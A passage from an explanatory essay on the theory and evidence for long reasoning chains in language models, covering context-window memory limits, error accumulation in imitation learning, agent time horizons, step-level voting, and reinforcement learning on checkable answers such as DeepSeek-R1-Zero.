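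Magen and colleagues also trained such a neuron. An ordinary image-recognition network was first trained to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and it classified 72.15% of the test images correctly. They recorded all the network's internal values on 4,000 images, arranged these values as chains, and trained a single neuron to continue the chains. The neuron matched the network's answer on more than 99% of the test images and was right on about 72.1%. Training the neuron took roughly five minutes on one graphics processor.

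This is strong evidence that the step itself can be extremely simple. It is much weaker evidence about learning from people, because the neuron had a full record of the internal workings of a network that could already do the task. The neuron also needs roughly as many weights as a densely connected circuit has connections, so it isn't small, and Magen and colleagues do not claim to have compressed anything. If one-way functions exist (they are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them), the record is also necessary, because no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these chains of linear steps from final answers alone.

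### The window as working memory

All these chains need a rule that can look back far enough. Joshi and colleagues note that a rule which looks only at the last d bits can meet at most 2ᵈ different situations, however long the chain runs, so it can't carry out a calculation that needs more than d bits of memory. The same is true of a transformer and its context window. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, worked out exactly what a window of a given length allows:

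WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)], for any s(n) ≥ n

Here n is the length of the input. SPACE[s(n)] is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve using a number of tape squares proportional to s(n). WINDOW[s(n)] is the set that a transformer can solve with a window proportional to s(n), if the number and precision of its weights stay the same for all inputs and its chain of thought can be as long as necessary. The theorem is that the two sets are equal. The window therefore has to grow with the memory a task needs, but not with its running time.

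In the easy half of the proof, a Turing machine imitates the transformer using at most a fixed multiple of s tape squares. The machine keeps the latest s tokens on its tape and works out the next token in extra space of about the same size. It then adds that token, deletes the oldest one, wipes the extra space and starts again.

For the other half, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue. Each new token enters at one end, and the oldest drops out at the other. The model has to repeat any information it still needs before that information drops out.

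For example, a model with a window of five tokens can add 1 to a binary number. Here the number is 11, written in binary with the lowest digit first as 1 1 0 1 and followed by a marker, #. Each token also records a mode, either "carry" or "copy", and the model starts in "carry".

| Oldest token | Mode | New token | Window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry | 0 | 1 0 1 # 0 |
| 1 | carry | 0 | 0 1 # 0 0 |
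| 0 | carry | 1 | 1 # 0 0 1 |
| 1 | copy | 1 | # 0 0 1 1 |
| # | copy | # | 0 0 1 1 # |

After five tokens, the window holds 0 0 1 1, which is 12, and the marker switches the mode back to "carry" for the next round. Each new token depends only on the oldest token in the window, which supplies the digit, and the newest, which supplies the mode. In Li and Wang's transformer, attention (the part of the network that looks up earlier tokens) retrieves these two tokens, and the rest of the network applies the table of rules. To handle longer inputs, Li and Wang change only the part of the model that encodes how far back a token is, so that attention finds the oldest token in a longer window.

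A counter also shows that a computation can run for a very long time with little memory. A counter with 100 binary digits and a marker needs a window of 101 tokens, and it can count to about 10³⁰ before it returns to zero. Similarly, a solver for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, can work with a modest amount of memory, but the number of steps it takes may grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

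Going round the whole queue is slow because each step of the Turing machine can take as many tokens as the window is long. A million steps on a million squares could take a trillion tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, later removed most of this slowdown. They divide the tape among many queues of different lengths and keep the symbols near the machine's current position in the short ones. This reduces the slowdown from a factor of s, the number of squares, to a factor of sᶜ, where c depends on the size of the model. Suppose the machine has two tapes and a million squares of memory, and the model has 6,000 attention units across all its layers, a realistic number today. Then sᶜ is about 1.03, leaving aside constant factors.

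Li and Wang argue that a Turing machine simulated by a transformer could itself search for methods, whereas Turing's human computer only applied a method that somebody had given him. Their example is Levin's universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side and checks their results. For any problem with checkable solutions, it is as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor. They take this to suggest that a single transformer of fixed size could in principle have a form of general reasoning ability.

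But the constant factor makes Levin's search impractical. The search gives a program of 100 bits only about one step in every 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, and most useful programs are far longer. So the example confirms that short steps can in principle include the discovery of new methods, but this way of discovering them takes far too long. People evidently don't find methods by trying every program.

### One model with one window

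In *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Cui, Wei and He (2026) object to how researchers describe such results. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything a Turing machine can compute, on inputs of any length. In Li and Wang's theorem, the window grows with the input. Cui and colleagues regard this as a family of different transformers, one for each input length, whereas a company deploys a single transformer with one window. They compare the family to a set of electronic circuits that each handle inputs of a single length, none of which anyone would call universal.

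What a model with a fixed window can compute depends on what happens when the text no longer fits. Cui and colleagues therefore analyse a system of three parts: the transformer, the rule for picking a token from its probabilities, and the context manager, which is the part of the scaffold that selects what goes into the window. They keep the transformer the same and change the context manager.

Suppose the manager can only do compaction. Whenever the window is nearly full, it has the model summarise the contents, then continues with the rest of the input. Cui and colleagues name the compaction commands in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples. They prove that such a system has only constant memory, meaning its memory doesn't grow with the length of the input.

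In outline, the proof shows that a Turing machine with a fixed amount of memory can imitate the system. The machine reads the input once from left to right, copying it onto a separate tape until the tape holds as much as the window would. It then computes the summary, erases everything else on the tape and reads on. It never has to return to earlier input, because the system can't either. The tape never holds more than one window plus the space needed to compute one token, and both are fixed. A machine with fixed memory can recognise only regular languages, which are the patterns that a device with finitely many internal states can check.

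Such a device cannot check whether two long strings are identical. Suppose the input is a string of bits, then a separator, then another string. When the system reaches the separator, it retains only what the window holds of the first string. If there are more possible strings than possible window contents, two different first strings must leave the same contents in the window. The system will then give the same answer for both, even when the second string matches only one of them, so one of the answers will be wrong. For the same reason, it cannot recognise arbitrarily long palindromes or check the sum of two arbitrarily long binary numbers.

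How restrictive this is depends on the size of the constant. If a window holds a million tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, each token can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The window can therefore hold at most about 16.6 million bits, or roughly 2 megabytes, which allows 10 to the power of 5 million different windows. The system is certain to fail at comparing strings only if they are longer than about 16.6 million bits.

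A laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, so by the same reasoning it can recognise only regular languages, but this tells us little about what a laptop can do in practice. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has nearly 8,000 times as much memory as the window. In practice, the limit matters when a task's working state doesn't fit into the window's 2 megabytes, and often much less is available. Only the summary remains after a compaction, and a summary of 10,000 tokens can hold at most about 21 kilobytes of information. A summary in English holds far less than that, because most sequences of tokens are not English.

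Another kind of manager keeps a string of text outside the window and never summarises it. At each step, it feeds the beginning of the string to the model, removes one token from the front and appends the model's new token to the end. This is Li and Wang's queue, except that most of it lies outside the window. The string stays the same length as the original input, so the memory grows in proportion to the input. Cui and colleagues show that this system can compute anything a Turing machine with that much memory can, even if the window holds only two tokens.

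If the model can append up to two tokens for each one it removes, the string can grow without limit. Schuurmans and colleagues show that the system is then Turing-complete, as is one that can read from and write to external storage. This storage serves the same purpose as the unlimited supply of paper for Turing's worker.

| What the context manager does | Memory available |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with summaries | At most constant |
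| Removes one token and appends one | Proportional to the input |
| Removes one token and appends up to two | Unlimited |
| Reads and writes external storage | Unlimited |

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, show that transformers which summarise their own chain of thought can simulate Turing machines. They let the model grow with the logarithm of the memory the task needs. This does not contradict the top row, because their result describes a family of models, while that of Cui and colleagues describes a single model.

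The objection is right about what "Turing-complete" means, and it explains why two systems built on the same model can differ so much. But adding parts can also easily make a system universal. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that if the context manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. Many current agents can run code and edit files, so a fixed window places no theoretical limit on them beyond the size of their storage. It is harder for the model to store the right information and retrieve it when it matters, and none of these theorems covers that.

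### Whether training finds such solutions

Li and Wang's theorem is about what is possible in principle. They set their transformer's weights by hand, and most of the entries in its attention matrices are zero. Malach, and Magen and colleagues, consider training, but on data constructed for the purpose. People write in steps sized for human readers, who can fill in gaps. Magen and colleagues conclude that a chain should spell out steps that the particular predictor can represent and learn, and they note that chains in existing text are hard to control. They see more promise in having a stronger model write chains for a weaker one, though this requires a stronger model that can already do the task.

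One of Malach's experiments shows how much the form of the training text can matter. A fairly simple network with 775 million weights and no attention mechanism learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from examples that spelled out every step of the school method. It got exactly the right answer on 96.9% of the problems held back from training. GPT-3.5 got 1.2% of the same problems right, and another team had measured 5.3% for GPT-4. Both had almost certainly trained on many explanations of long multiplication, but evidently that had not taught them to carry it out reliably. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures don't show what current models can do.

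Training on complete steps did not guarantee success either. When Malach trained a small transformer with 70 million weights on the same chains, it got only 72% of individual digits right. Malach notes that a larger one might have done better. But even when a network can represent a method and its training data sets the method out in full, the training it receives may not be enough for it to learn the method.

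Some researchers now test their theorems against what trained models learn. Brösamle and Eckstein analyse transformers with rounding errors like those of real ones, and they trained models on Sudoku to test their theory. Its predictions were closer to what the models could learn than those of earlier theories that assumed very high precision. Cui and colleagues also want theorists to go beyond Turing-completeness and state what a model can learn with given resources.

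The learning guarantees also assume that new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Malach's predictor approximates the target function on inputs like those it trained on, and Joshi and colleagues define their error rate in the same way. A model can meet that standard and still fail on a kind of problem that was rare or missing in its training data. Those problems matter most for a general problem-solver. Many rules fit the training text, and how a model handles unfamiliar problems depends on which of them it has learned.

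## How errors accumulate along a chain

A long chain of reasoning can lead a model into unfamiliar problems even when the original question was ordinary. The model continues from its own text when it is used, so one mistake can put it in a situation that the people it learned to imitate never faced.

Robotics researchers ran into this problem long before large language models existed. Suppose a program learns to steer a racing kart in a video game by copying a skilled player. The player stays near the middle of the track, so nearly all the examples show what to do there. When the program makes a small error and drifts towards the edge, its view of the track is one that the examples hardly cover. It is then more likely to make another error, which takes it even further from the examples.

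### Drift and the quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly errors can accumulate. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and suppose each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate, measured only in situations the expert reaches.

Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert could be in. The chance that the first mistake comes at a particular step is therefore at most the error rate for that step. Added up over T steps, the chance of any mistake is at most Tε. After a mistake there are no guarantees, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which comes to at most T. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

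cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the extra cost is at most 10 over 100 steps and at most 40 over 200 steps.

In some tasks the cost really does grow this fast. Suppose a clerk reads a string of bits and, after each one, writes down whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. She uses only the new bit and her previous entry. If an imitator slips once, all its later entries are wrong until another slip happens to put them right. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a task that behaves like this:

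T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 0.001, this comes to 4.7 wrong entries in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. If each error affected only its own entry, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

### Correction data

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then drives by itself while the computer records the situations it gets into, and the expert labels each one with what she would have done. The program trains again on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the data includes many examples of what the expert would do at the edge of the track.

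The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself gets into. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can get the kart back to the middle within three steps, u is about 3, and the extra cost over 100 steps is at most about 0.3. Doubling the length of the task doubles this limit. But if a wrong turn sends the kart over a cliff and ends the race, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of the task's length.

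DAgger needs an expert who is available during training, and it helps only if the expert could recover from the imitator's mistakes. For a language model, people would have to read the model's flawed drafts and write what should come next. Training by reward also exposes a model to its own mistakes, without a person writing the corrections.

### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitators don't always need correction data to avoid quadratic growth. They studied learners that train on n complete demonstrations with the log-loss, the same penalty that language models train on. If certain conditions hold, the learner's expected shortfall compared with the expert is at most proportional to

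R × log |Π| / n

Here |Π| is the number of rules the learner can choose from, and R is the largest total reward the task offers. The formula does not include the length of the task, but if each step can give a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, and the shortfall grows linearly with that number.

The reason is similar to the one that removed chain length from Joshi and colleagues' formula for finite families of rules. Log-loss adds up over a demonstration, so a learner with a low total is likely to complete the whole task without departing from what the expert would do. Longer demonstrations also provide more chances to detect a wrong rule. The older analysis was about how much damage a given error rate per step could do, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how low that rate would be after training.

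Their result requires that the learner's available rules include the expert's own and that the same rule apply at every step. If each step has its own rule, the quadratic growth returns. The expert must also be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert sometimes varies and every step carries a payoff, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that u measures.

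Human writers are not deterministic in this sense. Two writers will continue the same paragraph differently, and their choices depend on memories that aren't on the page. The demonstrations also have to be as long as the task, and few people write down every step of a week's work. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model will avoid drift on long tasks, though it does show that copying doesn't inherently make errors grow with the square of the task's length. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse relative to the expert. Length also mattered little in small tests on generating text, though those results were less clear-cut.

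### A constant error rate

A simpler model leaves drift out. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the whole chain. The chain then gets through n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives

n = ln s / ln (1 − e) ≈ −ln s / e

The approximation is good when e is small. Since −ln 0.5 is about 0.69 and −ln 0.8 is about 0.22, a chain of about 0.69/e steps succeeds half the time, and a chain of about 0.22/e steps succeeds 80% of the time.

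| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on such a test but makes the achievable chain ten times as long. The formula can also support pessimism, because a model would have to make fewer than 7 errors in ten million steps to get through a million steps half the time. Sinha and colleagues note that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

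Both readings depend on errors being independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair.

### Half-lives for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to real tasks. He used data from the research organisation METR, which had timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI agents attempt them. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*. This means that for each minute a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

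S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about a seventieth of it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to his prediction, given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own study, reports that models' 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons, lower than he predicted. He took the overall fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very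 good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would suggest. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also pointed out that the data mixed people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

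In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, below 1 if it falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. It estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. This seemed to show that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. But METR's type of curve fitted the data slightly better, and it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The data are therefore little help in estimating how long a task an agent can complete almost every time.

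Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can also make the hazard rate appear to fall when it is constant on each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and eight hours on easy ones, with equal numbers of each. It then succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard rate were the same for all tasks, this would imply 6% success on eight-hour tasks, but the actual average is 25%, almost all of it from the easy tasks. Ord raised the possibility of this averaging effect in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

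Zhao proposes solving this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, two independent runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rate falls during a task, both one-hour runs should succeed no more often than the two-hour run. In METR's data, two runs by the best models both succeeded more often than one run of a task twice as long. For the typical frontier model, two runs both succeeded about as often as one run of a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

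This might mean that the hazard rate rises as an agent works, as it would if errors led to more errors. It might also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The result depends on assumptions that Zhao acknowledges cannot be checked with the data. It also disappears in the newer of METR's two datasets when Zhao uses only the tasks on which METR timed people. Researchers have to follow agents step by step to find out whether they recover from mistakes.

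### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made at least one error by turn 15 more than half the time. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be at most 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

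The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so wrong totals carried forward don't explain the decline. The text was getting longer, which can hurt performance by itself, but it also contained more of the model's own mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, controlled what fraction were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. Accuracy fell further as the fraction of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still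 got worse when it contained some.

This makes sense for a system trained to predict text. Someone who has got the last ten sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, so a good predictor should expect another error. Better prediction doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse.

Reasoning models did not show self-conditioning in this test. Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or the models may have been ignoring their earlier answers, since their written reasoning didn't refer to them. Removing the earlier turns from the window also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second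 explanation. But an agent writing a large program can't ignore the code it has already written, so it may not be able to avoid self-conditioning this way. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents working on more realistic tasks, such as online shopping.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without any written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. GPT-5's result would mean about one error per 10,000 steps if its errors were independent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts probably understate what current ones can do. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

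### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got much further with a weaker model by taking a vote among its answers at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

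The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer had three more votes than any other, then put the resulting position in the prompt for the next move.

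If each vote is independently right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With a p of 0.999 and no voting, about a thousand of the million moves would be wrong. With a lead of three, the wrong answer wins only about once in a billion votes, so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1%. The lead needed for a given overall success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

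Voting on long stretches of work is much less efficient because answers with many chances for error rarely match. With the same p, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that voting on blocks of 10,000 moves would take about 22,000 times as much computation as voting on single moves. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting made their models' chains only slightly longer, but the votes were on whole answers rather than single steps.

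Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that a few steps repeatedly caused the same kind of trouble, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, apparently because the model became confused as its reasoning went on.

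The method needed steps that were known in advance. Somebody had to define one move as one step, write down a strategy that determines every move, and know that the next call would need only the position of the disks. The right answer also had to be more likely than any wrong one, and the votes had to be easy to compare. Meyerson and colleagues chose this set-up to separate carrying out instructions from having ideas about how to solve a problem, and they treat how to find good steps as an open question. Their model, like Turing's worker, was applying a finished method. They acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle, so the result matters only as evidence about long chains.

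It is strong evidence for the narrower point that an unreliable model can carry out a very long chain reliably if something outside it removes errors faster than they accumulate. Each call also started with a clean prompt, so the model's context never contained a long history of its own mistakes.

### Checking and backtracking

Voting prevents most errors from entering the chain, but a model can also notice errors later and go back to correct them. Suppose a task has 10,000 steps, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error. Without checks, the model has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of success. Now suppose a perfect checker looks at the work every 100 steps and sends the model back to the last good point if it finds an error. Each block of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, so the model needs about 1.1 attempts per block. It always finishes, after about 11,000 steps on average.

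The checks have to be frequent enough. If the checker ran only every 5,000 steps, each block would need about 149 attempts. It also has to catch nearly every error. If it missed one wrong block in ten, the chance of getting all 10,000 steps right would drop to about 35%. A checker that misses a fixed share of errors allows longer chains, about ten times longer in this case, but the success rate still falls exponentially with length. False alarms affect correctness less, but a checker that often rejects good work can make the model redo it many times.

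A model that checks itself may miss the errors it tends to make. Suppose it makes ten errors in 10,000 steps, and one of them comes from a misunderstanding that also affects its checking. Even if it catches the other nine, its error rate can't go below 1 in 10,000, and a chain of about 6,900 steps will still fail half the time. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their own answers did not completely remove self-conditioning.

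Checks that don't rely on the model's judgement avoid this problem. A program can confirm that a move in the Towers of Hanoi is legal or that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes sound checks on individual claims from debates between models, in which a message can be persuasive, confident and wrong. Software tests lie in between, because they reliably catch the errors they test for and no others.

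The model also has to respond usefully to an error once it is detected. METR's study compared failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model, and found that the later one was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. But both struggled in settings without clear feedback. Some errors can't be undone. An agent can restore an earlier version of a file, but it can't take back an email that somebody has already read. Whether errors could be undone also determined whether DAgger's correction data would help.

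In mathematics and much of programming, a model can often get a reliable check within minutes and restart from a saved copy if something is wrong. In research, a badly chosen question may look fine at every step, and the problem may become clear only after months of work. The researcher then has to judge whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was poor. A model that imitates human reasoning might do each step as well as a person and still continue when it should go back to an earlier step.

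## What human text leaves out and what training by reward adds

Published writing contains few examples of people going back to an earlier step, because authors usually delete the steps they went back from.

Thirty-one dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cannot cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a plain eight-by-eight board. A textbook can prove this in four sentences. If the squares are coloured black and white, as on a chessboard, every domino covers one square of each colour. The two missing corners had the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. But 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

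Someone meeting the puzzle for the first time would probably start by laying dominoes. She gets 30 of them down, and the two squares left over aren't neighbours. She counts 62 squares, but that number is even, so it doesn't rule out a complete covering. Then she looks at the rows. The top row has seven squares, so an odd number of dominoes must stick out of it into the second row. The same is true of each later row until the last, where the dominoes fit, so she drops the idea. Finally she marks the leftover squares from several failed attempts and notices that they are always an even number of steps apart. On a chessboard, such squares have the same colour, which gives her the proof.

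Her idea about rows would have worked too. If she had done the same with columns, she would have seen that the number of vertical dominoes and the number of horizontal ones must both be odd. Their total would then be even, but there are 31 dominoes. The textbook leaves out both this nearly successful attempt and her reason for abandoning it.

A model that trains on the textbook has to predict the word "Colour" straight after the statement of the puzzle. Colouring the board would be a short step if the text included the failed attempts, but without them it is a large one. This puzzle is famous, so a large model will probably have learned the trick. On an unfamiliar problem, the model has to take a similarly large step unaided, or write out a kind of search that its training text rarely showed. So premise 3 of the argument from short steps, that human writing shows enough of them, is weakest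 for the steps people take before they know the answer. Some of those steps survive in forum threads, lecture transcripts and the revision histories of programs, but few authors keep a full record.

Some evidence suggests that the missing material would help a predictor. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), people chatting with AI models noted their reactions to each reply and their reasons for sending each message. When three leading models predicted the people's next messages, access to these notes raised the average score for similarity in meaning from 21.6 to 30.6. The notes evidently held information that the conversation did not, though a person's reason for sending a message may give away part of the message, and chatting is very different from proving theorems.

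### Writing the thoughts down

Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while they solve problems, but typing up and coding the recordings takes so much work that most studies were small. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated that work for 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A finished solution for 4, 7, 8 and 8 is one line, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The recordings also contain the combinations people tried before reaching a solution, which the software turned into search graphs. The software's coding agreed only moderately well with that of human coders, even though the game involves only four numbers and four operations.

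The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tried to collect such records on a larger scale for use in training. Its Visible Thoughts Project (MIRI, 2021) offered human authors $1.2 million in prizes to write text adventures together with the thoughts behind them. In these adventures, a player types an action and a "dungeon master" responds. Before each response, the author wrote down what the dungeon master was considering, such as what the characters know, where the tension lies, or which facts to remember. The author could also add notes in curly braces, for example to record the dungeon master noticing that the story was going nowhere and that it was time to back up. MIRI wanted thoughts that helped produce the text, not explanations added afterwards.

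MIRI planned to train a model in two modes. In the first, the model would predict the next thought from the story and the earlier thoughts. In the second, it would predict the next piece of the story with the new thought included. Both modes would use the log-loss, so this was still imitation learning, but the training data included some of the thinking that text usually leaves out. MIRI mainly wanted to make models easier to understand, but thought the stories might also become more coherent.

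The plan shows how much work it takes to produce human traces. MIRI estimated that a run of 1,000 steps would contain about 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and take a skilled author two months. A dataset of 100 runs would take about 20 author-years and contain 30 million words, or roughly 40 million tokens, whereas large models train on trillions. MIRI later paid $10 a step. It stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024.

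Models that reason at length have since become a much cheaper source of traces. *Virgo* (2025) tried to reproduce the long reasoning of OpenAI's o1 in a model that also handles images. It used about 5,000 written traces from two earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-preview, and 3,700 of these traces were about mathematics. A student model trained on such traces still learns by imitation, but it imitates other models instead of people.

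A few thousand examples can teach a model to keep going, try another approach and check its work, but they can't teach it much mathematics that it doesn't already know. They might also teach it only to sound as if it were checking. To tell the difference, researchers have to test whether the trained model solves problems that it couldn't solve before, and the same question arises about training by reward.

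### Reward without demonstrations

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a particularly clear case of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Its developers started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they used no human-annotated reasoning traces.

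The bakery problem, whose answer is 9, can serve to show how the method works. The training program has the model write several attempts, say eight. Fixed instructions tell it to put its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. A checker gives an attempt 1 if the answer is 9 and 0 if it isn't (for programming tasks, it can run the code), and there is a further reward for keeping to the format. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

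advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If two of the eight attempts are right and we ignore the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The updated model then attempts other problems.

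The checker scores only the final answer, so rewarding a correct attempt also makes any pointless detour in it more likely. But if the model wrote 146, multiplied again and got 144, checking becomes more likely too, even if no author ever published such a correction. Reward can therefore strengthen the parts of the process that published text tends to omit.

However, the model has to produce correct solutions first. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. The model then learns nothing from the problem, even though it has the most to learn from problems of this kind.

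*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote among its answers. Its responses also grew longer. DeepSeek's researchers described an "aha moment" at which the model began to reconsider what it had written, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" often mark these points.

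R1-Zero still had human reasoning to learn from. Its base model had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which must have included worked solutions and some passages where writers reconsidered their reasoning. According to *Thoughtology*, the source of R1-Zero's training questions is also not public.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages. Its rewards did not require the reasoning to look like a person's. For R1, the version meant for people to use, DeepSeek brought back imitation, partly to make the reasoning easier to read. It first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Later it fine-tuned the model on a selection of model-written answers and other material.

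### The dispute over new abilities

A score that rises from 15.6% to 71.0% can mean two things. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now reliably solve problems that it used to solve once in a while. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out which by giving models many attempts. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

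pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

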